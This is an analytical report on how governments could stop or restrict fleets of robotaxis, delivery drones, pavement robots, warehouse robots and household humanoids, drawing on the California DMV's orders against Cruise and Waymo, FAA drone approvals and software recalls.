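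### Cutting one fleet off the mobile network

A government can disconnect a fleet without switching off a city's phone masts. Each car's modem identifies itself to the network with a SIM card, and a mobile carrier can block a list of SIM cards much as it blocks stolen phones. Other customers would keep their service, including people calling an ambulance. If the carriers cooperated, they could do this in minutes, and under the companies' present rules many of the cars would then stop.

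The way companies protect their connections may make their fleets easier to cut off. Zoox's cars communicate over a private wireless network that only authorised Zoox devices can use. Companies often rent such networks from a commercial carrier, which could close the whole network at once. The carrier needs a licence from the state, so it has good reason to obey an order to do so.

The company could respond by using SIM cards from several carriers or from abroad. The Yutong bus in Oslo had a Romanian SIM card. Local carriers can refuse foreign cards too, but they first have to know which ones belong to the fleet. If fitting a new card takes ten minutes, 20 technicians could refit 1,000 cars in just over eight hours, not counting the time needed to reach cars that had stopped in streets across the city.

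A basic dispatch service also needs little data. If each of 1,000 cars exchanged a one-kilobyte message with the server every ten seconds, the fleet would use 0.8 megabits per second, less than one high-definition video stream. Remote assistance needs far more, because agents have to see live pictures. A company that lost its normal connection might therefore still be able to send cars to destinations, but not to help them when they got stuck.

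### Satellites

Satellites could carry this traffic without a local carrier. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, sells an antenna about the size of a laptop that draws a few tens of watts, far less than the 2.5 kilowatts assumed earlier for a robotaxi's onboard systems. Tall buildings and tunnels would interrupt the signal, so a car in a city centre would need software that could tolerate long gaps in connection. A fleet that relies on mobile masts today would also need a satellite antenna on the roof of every car.

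Governments license satellite services as they license mobile carriers, but they have less power over a company whose satellites and ground stations are elsewhere. Starlink terminals have worked in Iran without the government's permission, and Iran complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The American government has far more influence over SpaceX, which operates Starlink. Tesla is unusual because Musk also runs SpaceX and could in principle give Tesla's cars their own satellite link. A government could still jam the signal, but jamming it across a whole city is harder than blocking a list of SIM cards.

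### Servers in other countries

The servers that assign trips can be almost anywhere, because trip assignment still works with a delay of a second or more. A robotaxi in London could receive its assignments from a data centre in Britain, Ireland or California without its passengers noticing. Large internet companies also keep copies of important systems in several data centres, so closing one data centre would probably have as little effect as closing one of Waymo's assistance centres.

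A host country could require the company to keep its servers under the jurisdiction of local courts. The government could then switch the servers off, but it would not gain control of the fleet if the private keys and the engineers stayed abroad. Britain and Dubai could face this problem with Baidu as well as with American companies. The company's home government could order its engineers to stop the cars in London or Dubai, or to collect pictures from them.

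The United States has tried to protect itself against this with the Department of Commerce's 2025 connected-vehicle rule, which Waymo supports. The rule bans software from suppliers under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction starting with cars of model year 2027, and their communications hardware starting with model year 2030. From model year 2027, Chinese-controlled carmakers also may not sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

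The rule focuses on parts that could give outsiders remote access to the car, and does not generally ban Chinese bodies, batteries or tyres. Waymo fits its own driving system to the Chinese-built Ojai in Arizona, so the vehicle need not come with Chinese driving software. The rule's main weakness is that it restricts who supplies the technology but does little to restrict where people operate it. It does not cover Waymo's agents in the Philippines, for example, because that country is not on the list. The rule makes it harder for the Chinese government to stop an American fleet, but it gives American officials no keys of their own, so they would still need the company's engineers to send the command.

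## Delivery robots, drones and humanoids

A typical robotaxi weighs about two tonnes and charges at a depot with heavy wiring. Many other robots are light enough for one or two people to lift, and their batteries hold about a hundredth as much energy. They run out of power sooner, but they can recharge in far more places, so closing a few depots would do little to stop them.

### A drone delivery, step by step

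The Californian company Zipline runs one of the best-documented drone fleets, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, publishes reviews of Zipline's plans. The company had made more than 2.5 million deliveries by July 2026, a million of them in the previous year, according to Zipline (2026).

Zipline's newer drone, the Platform 2, weighs 55 pounds (25 kilograms) and carries up to 8 pounds. It waits on a charging tower until a customer orders something, then climbs to about 330 feet and flies to a pickup point, where it lowers a pod on a tether to collect the package. It lowers the pod again at the customer's home, then flies back to a charger. The Arizona Daily Star's *Zipline proposes up to 65,000 daily drone deliveries over Tucson* gives its range as roughly 20 miles between charges.

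The drone cruises at 70 miles per hour according to Zipline and 47 according to the FAA, so a 20-mile flight lasts only 17 to 26 minutes. That is enough for ordinary deliveries, since the average flight takes three minutes, according to Zipline (2026).

Zipline's co-founder Ryan Oksenhorn said in September 2026 that a software update had shortened the median delivery by 48 seconds and left an average of 40.6 watt-hours more in the drone's battery, according to DroneXL's *Zipline*. If the whole saving came from those 48 seconds, the drone was drawing about 3 kilowatts, roughly half as much as the robotaxi in the earlier charging example. Twenty minutes at that rate would use 1 kilowatt-hour, compared with the car's 80.

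A busy drone fleet would stop very soon without power for charging. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2025) allows Zipline to use up to 75 sites in Dallas-Fort Worth, with 500 docks in total and up to 400 deliveries a day at each site. At those limits, each dock would serve 60 deliveries a day, or nearly four an hour in the daytime. If there were one drone per dock and each delivery took five miles of flying, even a fully charged drone would run down in about an hour.

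Sending the drones out in turns, as a robotaxi company could do with its cars, would not help much. Five hundred full batteries would cover 2,000 deliveries, a fifteenth of the daily limit.

### Docks on other companies' land

The docks are hard to close because there are so many. Drones usually fly within 5 to 10 miles of their base, so a company needs bases all over a city. It typically puts them in the car parks or on the roofs of partner businesses and has to build very little, according to the FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026).

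Zipline wants up to 65 charging stations and 1,300 pickup points in each of Phoenix and Tucson, according to AVweb's *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*. Some of the charging towers hold as many as 36 drones. A city would need about 550 police officers working 40 hours a week to keep two at each of 65 stations around the clock, compared with about 42 to guard five robotaxi depots the same way.

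Closing only some docks might just move the drones elsewhere. Zipline says its Platform 2 drone can fly 24 miles one way and recharge at a different dock, so drones could leave a city that closed its docks and land in the next county.

By contrast, Zipline's older drone, the Platform 1, can fly a round trip of more than 120 miles in about two hours, but it depends on a central base. At Pea Ridge in Arkansas, a launcher throws it into the air and a wire catches it when it returns, according to the FAA's *Reevaluation of the Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026). That one base serves about 1,200 square miles, so police could stop all Platform 1 flights in the area by occupying it.

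Although the newer docks are numerous, they also depend on Zipline's customers, who own the land they stand on. Walmart is a major customer in both Dallas-Fort Worth and Arkansas. A government could ask Walmart to unplug the docks at its stores, which would be simpler than sending police to each one. Having the utility cut power to a whole store would also shut off its freezers.

Zipline's drones charge by flying under a charging station and connecting upwards, as UAV Coach's *Zipline Is Poised to Revolutionize Drone Delivery* explains, so they can't plug straight into a wall socket. But staff could probably build a cable to charge them from one. An ordinary American socket supplies about 1.4 kilowatts, or 1 kilowatt-hour in about 45 minutes.

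### Permission to fly

Drones need more official permission than robotaxis. To deliver goods for payment beyond the pilot's sight, a company needs an air carrier certificate from the FAA. Only eight companies had one in July 2026, according to Engadget's *DoorDash unveils its own drone delivery service after FAA approval* (2026). The FAA must also approve each area where a company flies, and the company must apply again to add a base or change its hours.

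These reviews typically take six to eight months, but the FAA can work faster. DroneXL reports that it approved 34 Amazon drone bases between February and June 2026, 22 of them on one day. The national assessment the FAA completed in July should speed up later approvals, because companies can rely on it instead of starting a new environmental review each time.

A broader rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, called Part 108, was due by 7 December 2026. The White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since July, and the FAA still had not issued it in early December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA expects deliveries under the rule to begin one to two years after it comes out.

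Cities can't close the airspace, but they control zoning and some permits for drone docks. They may not hear about a company's plans early enough to use that power. Jen Allen, a supervisor in Pima County, which includes Tucson, learned of Zipline's proposal when a reporter called her.

The FAA's permission meets most of the criteria for a chokepoint. One agency controls it, the company cannot get it elsewhere, and withdrawing it would immediately make every delivery flight illegal. But a drone can take off without permission, so a government would need a physical way to stop the flights of a company that ignored the FAA.

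Police who could track a Platform 2 drone would soon find a dock it uses, because it has to land within about half an hour. A robotaxi's depot would be harder to find this way, because the car may drive around all day before it returns.

The government could also shut the company out of the software that coordinates drone traffic. Companies use it to reserve routes so that their drones don't collide. It supported 500,000 American flights in the first five months of 2026, according to CANSO's *Scaling up drone operations*. The company could still fly its drones without access, but flying would become more dangerous for everyone, including the companies that obeyed the law.

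### How many drones one pilot may supervise

The FAA sets limits on how many drones one pilot may fly at once, and they vary widely with the type of work.

*The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by the drone manufacturer Skydio, describes approvals that let one police pilot oversee up to four drones. Las Vegas police received the first in September 2025. The security company Sunflower Labs may fly six drones per pilot, according to Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. Percepto, which inspects industrial sites, was approved for up to 30 per operator, according to The Droning Company's *Percepto Gets FAA Approval to Operate Drone Fleet with One Operator* (2023).

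The highest of these limits is 50 drones per pilot, in the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing, a delivery company owned by Alphabet, which also owns Waymo. The waiver applied only from May to August 2025 and only in areas closed to the public, so it doesn't show how many drones a Wing pilot may supervise over people's homes.

| Company or user | Drones per pilot | Type of work | Date of approval |
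|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas police (Skydio drones) | 4 | emergency calls | September 2025 |
| Sunflower Labs | 6 | security patrols | not given |
| Percepto | 30 | industrial inspection | November 2023 |
| Wing | 50 | flights in closed areas | May 2025 |

These limits apply only to drones in the air, so a pilot can be responsible for a larger fleet. Each Sunflower drone can fly for up to eight hours a day, or a third of the time, so the company calculates that one pilot could support at least 18 of its systems.

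Wing has pilots in Palo Alto and the Dallas area who each oversee many home-delivery flights across a whole service area, but the company does not say how many. Zipline told DroneXL that its staff monitor every flight, but did not say how many each person watches. No one steers Zipline's drones with a joystick.

A low limit on drones per pilot would make a large delivery service expensive. At the maximum permitted in Dallas-Fort Worth, Zipline would make about 1,900 deliveries an hour in the daytime. If each took ten minutes, about 317 drones would be in the air at once. Supervising them would take seven pilots if each could oversee 50 drones, but 80 if each could oversee only four. The FAA could therefore shrink a fleet by lowering the limit, if the company obeyed. The FAA could also cancel Wing's waiver at any time.

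The control software can also make it easy to stop a fleet. The latest version of Skydio's software lets a pilot use a single command to make all of their drones pause, descend, or return and land, according to DroneXL (2026). This would be very useful to a government, but only if it had access to the pilot's controls or the pilot cooperated.

Cutting the radio link could also bring drones down. Wing's waiver required each drone to have a separate system that could end its flight safely if the normal controls failed. It also required automatic emergency actions, such as returning to base or descending. A company that wanted to resist could change these settings, as it could with robotaxis.

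### What Zipline has demonstrated

Zipline claims all its flights are fully autonomous. Its millions of deliveries are good evidence that the drones can fly ordinary routes without a person steering them. But the company relies on people to watch the flights, maintain the drones and collect those that come down in the wrong place.

When Zipline's Platform 2 drone can't fly safely, it stops its propellers and opens a parachute, and Zipline sends a local team to fetch it. This happened twice in Texas in 2026. One drone landed on a residential street in Greenville in July, about three feet from a parked pickup truck. Another came down in the traffic lanes of Highway 6 in Cypress, near Houston, in September. No one was hurt. Zipline has not published the cause of either failure.

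The planned fleets are also much larger than the present ones. A million deliveries a year worldwide is about 2,700 a day, whereas the Arizona proposal alone would allow 130,000 a day. At the Cleveland Clinic's new service in Ohio, four drones make about 20 deliveries a week. The dispersed network that police would find so hard to close is still mostly a plan. Zipline did not tell DroneXL how many of its 75 permitted sites in Dallas-Fort Worth are in use.

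### Pavement delivery robots

Wheeled pavement robots deliver meals and groceries, usually at little more than walking speed. Serve Robotics, which delivers for Uber Eats and DoorDash, had built a fleet of more than 2,000 in the United States by the end of 2025. It claims its third-generation robot can work for up to 14 hours on a charge, about as long as a robotaxi.

These robots need much less electricity than cars. If a robot draws 100 watts on average, it would use 1.4 kilowatt-hours in fourteen hours of work, which an ordinary American socket can supply in about an hour. A thousand such robots would need 1.4 megawatt-hours a day, about a seventieth of what the same number of robotaxis would use. A diesel generator could produce this by burning 350 to 470 litres of fuel, which a van could carry.

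Their bases can also be small. A back room or shipping container with a few sockets is enough for a dozen robots, and the company can rent another within days. If a government closed one base, staff could drive the robots to the next in a van.

Pavement delivery robots depend heavily on people. They handle much of the pavement on their own, but remote staff help with blocked paths and difficult road crossings. One company, Coco, began with remote drivers who steered its robots by video. When a robot tips over or gets stuck on a kerb, someone has to go and free it. If each of 1,000 robots needed this once every two days and one worker could rescue 20 a day, the operator would need 25 rescuers on duty each day. These numbers are assumptions, but at that rate, without rescuers, half the fleet would be out of service after one day.

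Cutting the robots' mobile connection would probably stop them sooner than closing their bases would. It would also do less harm than cutting off a robotaxi fleet. A stopped pavement robot can block someone in a wheelchair, which is a serious problem for that person, but it is unlikely to hold up an ambulance. Police could also lift many of the robots into vans by hand.

### Warehouse robots

Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had more than a million robots in its warehouses. Many of them are low, wheeled machines that carry shelves across a prepared floor and drive themselves to charging points in the same building. Central software assigns their jobs and plans their routes, so without it they would stop almost immediately, even with full batteries.

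Warehouse robots are the easiest of these machines to contain. They need markers on the floor, a local wireless network and a building designed around them, and most would be useless in the street. A government could stop them by locking the doors or cutting the building's power. The main harm would be delayed parcels.

### Humanoids

Humanoid robots are supposed to work in buildings designed for people, so they can use ordinary sockets. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid. 1X claims a battery life of about four hours. If NEO draws 200 watts on average, a socket could recharge it in just over half an hour.

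NEO also depends on teleoperation. When its owner wants a chore done that NEO can't do by itself, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset can control the robot's movements remotely to do it. In a demonstration for the Wall Street Journal before the launch, a person controlled NEO during every chore the newspaper showed. That was more than a year ago, and NEO may do more on its own now.

Factory and warehouse humanoids have a better record in narrow tasks. Agility Robotics reported in November 2025 that its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Digit runs for about four hours, according to the company, and can dock itself to recharge. Some other humanoids can swap their own batteries. Moving similar containers along a known route is much easier than tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, so Digit's success is weak evidence of what household robots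 can do.

Teleoperation needs many more people than remote assistance, because one person can control only one robot at a time. If each of 10,000 household robots needed an hour of teleoperation a day, the company would need 1,750 people working 40 hours a week. That is about one person for every six robots, whereas Waymo has one remote assistance agent for every ten cars, counting all shifts.

A government could therefore stop household humanoids from doing their harder chores by closing the teleoperation centre or blocking its connection. The robots could still do the chores they can manage alone, unless their software also needs the company's servers. Cutting off their electricity would be much harder, because it would mean cutting off the homes they work in. To take the robots away, police would need a legal basis to enter each home.

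### How the machines compare

The table applies the four tests to each machine's power supply. The times assume normal use and no replacement power.

| Machine | How concentrated is charging? | How soon does the fleet stop without it? | How easily can the company replace it? | Whose territory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | a few depots per city | within about 13 hours | public chargers, with staff to plug in the cars | the host country |
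| Zipline's newer drone | up to 75 sites in one metropolitan area | about an hour at full pace | other docks, or improvised cables | the host country |
| Zipline's older drone | one base per region | about two hours, longer with charged spare batteries | slowly, because it needs a launcher and a catching wire | the host country |
| Pavement robot | many small bases | within a day | almost any socket | the host country |
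| Warehouse robot | one building | within hours | a generator at the same building | the host country |
| Household humanoid | one home per robot | after about four hours of work | almost any socket | the host country |

Most of the smaller machines stop sooner than a robotaxi when they lose their power supply, but this helps a government only if it can keep them from charging elsewhere. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis needs megawatts, while 1,000 pavement robots or humanoids need so little power that they could charge from ordinary sockets all over a city. Drones would find it harder than those robots to charge elsewhere, but easier than robotaxis, because each charge is small but requires a special dock. Warehouse robots cannot charge elsewhere because they cannot leave the building that supplies them.

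For robots that can charge almost anywhere, servers, mobile connections and remote staff are more promising targets than electricity, if the government can reach them.

A company with several kinds of machine would be even harder to stop. DoorDash has developed both a delivery drone and a wheeled robot called Dot, and its software chooses between them and a human driver for each order. If the FAA grounded the drones, DoorDash could give many of the drones' orders to Dot or to human drivers.

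## How governments have stopped or restricted fleets

Governments have stopped robotaxis mainly by changing a company's permit. In the two best-documented American cases, a state agency sent the company an order and the company took its own cars off the road.

Both orders came from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether a company may run autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. Cities have much less power. San Francisco could only ask the commission to set safety requirements before letting robotaxis expand, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). When the city's mayor wanted Waymo's cars off the streets during the 2025 blackout, he had to text the company's co-chief executive.

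### The freeway order of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass police on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. Potter reports that video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

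The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, six days after the first incident and five after the second, but didn't announce this until 17 November. The restrictions cover Waymo's deployment permit, which allows it to serve the public, and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said that Waymo's driverless freeway trips posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

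The agency was slower than a count from November suggests, because Waymo's cars had already driven into construction zones on 18 May, nearly six months before the November order. The company stopped its freeway rides that month and recalled 3,871 cars in June. It returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Groveman told KQED that "prior restrictions" had followed the May incidents, but Waymo described its pause as voluntary in eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

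The order didn't affect most of Waymo's business. The company still provided more than half a million trips a week on surface streets and planned to keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Some journeys would take longer and might cost more. Because Waymo kept most of its business, the order was fairly easy to obey, and its compliance doesn't show how it would react to losing its whole service.

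Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It had offered them in those three cities and two California areas, out of 13 operating areas in total, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo told Engadget that it wanted to evaluate its cars' performance. It may also have hoped to avoid similar orders in other states.

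The timing suggests that publicity mattered too. Hogan dates the national pause to Wednesday 18 November, while other outlets reported it the day before. Both dates are about a week after the DMV issued its order but within a day of the order's announcement.

Waymo presumably carried out the order and its own wider pause by changing which roads its software could choose. There is no sign that officials had to interfere with a depot, cable or server. Compliance was also easy to check, because highway police can see whether driverless cars are using a freeway.

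The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not said how long this will take.

### What California's 2026 rules allow

The DMV probably based the order on rules California adopted on 28 April 2026, because they allow immediate restrictions if there is an "imminent hazard". Press reports do not cite the section the DMV used.

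Under the previous rules the DMV could suspend or revoke a deployment permit, which would stop a company's public service in the whole state. The new rules, in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also let it keep the permit in force and order narrower changes:

- fewer cars a day in an area that the DMV chooses
- no driving in certain places, on certain types of road or in certain weather
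- shorter hours of service
- a test driver or support worker in every car

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds speed limits to the list.

Requiring a person in every car could be almost as severe as a suspension. Staffing 1,000 cars for 16 hours a day would take 2,800 people working 40 hours a week. Few companies could hire that many quickly, so most of the fleet would stay parked even though the permit was still valid.

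How fast the DMV can act depends on its reason. If a company's insurance lapses or it ignores a request for information, the DMV must give 30 days' written notice. The company can ask for a hearing within ten days, and if the DMV has not reached a decision by the date the order is due to take effect, it must delay the order.

The DMV can act at once if a company has misrepresented safety information, deployed functions it did not disclose, or created an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. Requesting a hearing does not suspend the order. The DMV's director, or a DMV official whom the director appoints, conducts the hearing.

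An immediate order from the DMV would avoid much of the delay Santa Monica faced when it tried to close Waymo's depots at night. The city needed a judge to make Waymo stop, whereas the DMV can issue the order first and defend it afterwards. A company could ask a court to suspend the order, but it would have to keep its cars off the road while it waited.

### Emergency calls and geofencing

Since 1 July 2026, companies that deploy driverless cars in California have had to certify that remote staff will answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. During the 2025 blackout, dispatchers waited far longer than that on Waymo's hotline. The people who answer must know what is happening around the car. Remote staff must also be able to immobilise it, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

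The rules also let emergency officials clear an area with a geofence, a boundary that exists only on a digital map. The process has four steps.

1. The officials tell the company that they want to use geofencing, and the company has 30 business days to give them the technical information they need.
2. In an emergency, an official sends the company an electronic message that marks out an area and says how long to avoid it.
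3. Within two minutes, the company has to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. Cars already inside drive out, and the others plan routes around it.

The company has two minutes to instruct its cars to leave, but the limit doesn't cover how long the cars take to do so, and a car stuck behind a fire engine may need much longer. An earlier draft of the rule went further than the state law it was based on, and the California DMV narrowed the draft after receiving comments.

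A city that gave notice on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August to send its first message, so cities may not have been able to use the system during the gridlock of 4 July.

The clause that creates the duty sets no maximum size for the area, so a city might try to remove a whole fleet by drawing the boundary around the entire city. A court could well object to this use of an emergency power. The attempt would also work only if the company passed the instruction on to its cars, because the official's message goes to the company.

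If an autonomous car has an override system, the California DMV requires that police and firefighters be able to use it to immobilise or move the car, and that the company train them to do so. This helps when a robotaxi is blocking a fire station, but to stop a fleet of a thousand cars, officers would have to reach them one at a time.

Another of California's safety rules could make a fleet harder to stop. Companies must monitor their driverless cars continuously, over a communications network that has a backup. A government that wanted to disconnect the cars would probably have to block the backup as well.

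California's permit rules also apply to self-driving cars that people own. A household's Cybercab is hard to cut off from electricity, but its owner may use automated driving in the state only while the manufacturer has a valid permit. If the DMV suspended that permit, the manufacturer would have to tell owners and stop deploying cars with automated driving enabled. Here too, the state would depend on the manufacturer to switch the feature off remotely or persuade owners not to use it.

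### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which belonged to General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her. After stopping, it tried to pull over with her still underneath and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). Pulling over is meant to make a stopped car less dangerous, but here it may have injured her further.

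Cruise met DMV and highway patrol officials the next day. According to the DMV's order, the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention what the car did next. The DMV learned about this from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. It acted 22 days after the accident, but only 11 days after receiving the full video. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise could keep testing with a safety driver on board, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

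Cruise said it learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning and would stop all its driverless cars in San Francisco, KQED reported. Police could impound any car that drove under the suspended permit, but they do not seem to have needed to, because Cruise parked the cars itself.

Two days later, Cruise also paused its driverless service in the rest of the country. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In December it laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff. It put some cars back on the road with human drivers in 2024, but in December of that year GM announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. A later California State Assembly paper lists Cruise as having lost both permits.

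Cruise's case is stronger evidence than Waymo's that companies comply, because Cruise gave up its entire driverless service in its most important city. But Cruise still hoped to get its permits back, and running the cars illegally would have ruined its chances.

The narrower powers of 2026 may let the DMV act sooner, because it can now order a small restriction. In August 2023, a day after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The deployment rules did not then let the DMV order such a cut without suspending the permit. Waymo's order came much faster than Cruise's, but two cases are too few to show that the new rules were the reason, and the missing video also slowed the DMV in 2023.

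That delay shows another weakness of permits, which is that the DMV has to judge whether a fleet is safe while the company holds most of the recordings. The 2026 rules are meant to reduce this problem. They require quarterly reports on miles driven, system failures and immobilised cars, and let the DMV demand videos and sensor data after an incident. A company that fails to respond can lose its permit, but only after the 30 days' notice.

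### China's response to the Wuhan failure

Outside the United States, the best-documented case is China's response to the Apollo Go failure in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. No published order shows whether officials told Baidu to suspend its service there. The national freeze on new licences that followed did not revoke existing ones.

A freeze like this needs little enforcement, because the government just stops approving applications. It also puts pressure on the whole industry, since a failure by one company holds up its competitors. But it would not stop a fleet that was already large enough to worry the government.

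### Recalls by software update

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, can make a manufacturer recall vehicles nationwide to fix a dangerous defect. Owners of ordinary cars usually take them to a dealer for the repair. A recall to fix a robotaxi's software may not require a workshop visit.

1. The company decides that its cars have a safety defect, sometimes under pressure from NHTSA, and has five working days to report it.
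2. Its engineers write and test a new version of the software.
3. The company signs the update with its private key and sends it to the cars.
4. It tells NHTSA how many cars have received the update.

NHTSA can't carry out the second or third step itself, because it has neither the engineers who understand the software nor the key needed to make the cars accept a change. If a company refuses to recall its cars, NHTSA can investigate, order a recall and ask a federal court to enforce it, which can take months or years. The court would still have to order the company to send the update, because it couldn't send the update itself.

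Waymo filed its latest recall on 20 November 2026, nine days after the DMV restricted its permits. Hogan notes that the cars stayed in service. A recall requires the manufacturer to repair its vehicles, but does not normally forbid their use before then. In June, Waymo kept the affected cars off highways until they had the new software, but Waymo says it had started doing so voluntarily in May.

The fix also has to work. The cars entered the closure near Burlingame after the June recall, which was supposed to deal with construction zones. NHTSA does not normally approve an update before a company installs it, so a bad fix may show up only when the cars make the same mistake again.

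California can use a recall to stop a fleet. A company must send the DMV a copy of its defect report on the day it files the report with NHTSA, and the DMV may immediately suspend cars under an open recall of their automated driving system. If every car uses the defective software, the suspension could cover the whole fleet. A company can avoid this by updating its cars quickly, which gives it a good reason to cooperate.

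### Why the companies obeyed

In each of the four cases in the table, the company did what it was asked or acted before anyone forced it to. Police and transport officials in Wuhan helped move cars, but those cars had already stopped by themselves. There is no evidence that officials closed a depot, cut a cable or seized a server in any of the cases.

| Case | Authority | Legal basis | Time from incident to action | What stopped |
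|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | California DMV | unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information | 22 days | driverless driving in California |
| Waymo freeway order, November 2026 | California DMV | imminent hazard | 5 to 6 days | driverless freeway trips in California |
| Apollo Go, from April 2026 | Baidu in Wuhan, then national agencies | not published | 1 day in Wuhan, longer for the licence freeze | the Wuhan service and new licences |
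| Waymo recall, November 2026 | Waymo, under NHTSA's supervision | federal vehicle safety law | 15 days | nothing, because the remedy was an update |

Permits worked quickly in California because both companies wanted to keep operating legally. Waymo plans to grow to 20,000 cars and needs the goodwill of regulators in many states to do so, which is worth far more to it than a few more weeks of freeway rides in California. Almost any company that wants to sell robotaxi rides to the public has a similar reason to comply, since passengers have to be able to order its cars openly.

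These cases therefore can't show what would happen if a company refused. The orders show that governments can stop a willing company within days, but they didn't test any of the physical dependencies. For example, we don't know how long Cruise's cars could have run without a depot, or whether police could have impounded them faster than staff could hide them.

A company's managers arguably do not decide alone whether it obeys a government. Insurers, investors, partners and staff also have reasons to make it obey, and some of them could stop a fleet themselves.

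To keep a deployment permit in California, a company must show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages, through an insurance policy, a surety bond (another firm's promise to pay if the company does not) or its own funds. An insurer might refuse to cover cars that drove without a permit, and a serious crash could then be very expensive for the company. This would worry a small company more than Waymo, whose parent can afford to insure itself.

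Investors can do more damage, but they may take a long time. No regulator ordered GM to close Cruise's robotaxi business. GM decided to do so nearly 14 months after the suspension, and also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding the service. Lenders might act sooner, because loan agreements often require the borrower to obey the law. If Waymo's $5 billion of new debt carries such a condition, the company could find it harder to defy an order.

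Partners and staff could act within a day. Waymo's depot contractors would risk their other business with public bodies if they helped an illegal service. Engineers and remote assistance agents could resign or stay at home, particularly if they feared prosecution. The few engineers who can command the whole fleet would have the most influence. Managers might be unable to keep the cars running if these engineers refused to work. The engineers could also side with the government and order the cars back to their depots.

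## Whether a government could stop a fleet whose operating company resists

No permit dispute so far has tested whether a government could use a fleet's physical dependencies to stop it when the company ignores a lawful order. Suppose a company has 1,000 robotaxis in one American city. The state suspends its permit, a judge declines to pause the suspension, and the company keeps sending out its cars, which charge at five depots. At the staffing ratios of Avomo and Waymo, about 125 depot workers and 23 remote assistance agents are on duty at any moment. The company has made no special preparations.

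Uber came closest to this kind of resistance in December 2016, when it put self-driving cars on San Francisco streets without a testing permit. The California DMV ordered it to stop. Uber replied that its cars needed a person in the driver's seat and so did not meet the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle, according to KQED's *Uber to State*. Two days after the public launch, it again refused to stop, according to Reuters' *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016).

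Uber gave up after a week, following a meeting with officials from the DMV and the state attorney general's office (Fortune, 2016). The DMV also revoked the registrations of the 16 cars, saying it had issued them improperly because the cars were not properly marked as test vehicles (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). KQED could not tell whether Uber stopped before or after the revocation.

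Uber had only 16 cars, each with a person behind the wheel whom police could pull over. Stopping 1,000 driverless cars one at a time would be much harder. Tandon and colleagues list a 2022 case in which San Francisco police stopped a driverless car with its headlights off at night, and it briefly moved forward after the officer walked away. Ten crews each towing one car an hour would need just over four days of non-stop work to remove all 1,000. A government would probably try to cut off something the cars need instead.

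### How soon each cut would take effect

The times in the table are estimates. Those for remote assistance and mechanics are the least certain because they depend on assumptions about how often the robots have trouble.

| What the government cuts off | Estimated time until the fleet stops | Who can cut it off | What else suffers | What the company could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile connection | minutes under present stopping rules; a day or more if the company changes them | mobile carriers, on an official order | traffic, because cars stop in the road | other carriers within hours; satellites more slowly |
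| Servers | minutes, if every copy goes down | the government where the data centres are | fleets in other cities | copies in other countries |
| Engineers who can command the fleet | a few hours, if they call the cars in | the engineers themselves, or a government that can put pressure on them | very little, because the cars park themselves | other engineers with the same access |
| Remote assistance | half the cars within 7 hours, about 90% within a day | governments where the agents work | traffic, and fleets in other cities | agents elsewhere, field workers |
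| Access to depots | at once for parked cars, up to 13 hours for the rest | city or state police | streets near the depots | public chargers |
| Depot electricity | half the cars within 8 hours, all within 13; several days if the company rations their use | the utility, on an official order | traffic, and sometimes neighbours on the same line | public chargers, generators |
| Workers who plug in the cars | about a day | police, contractors or the workers themselves | very little | office staff |
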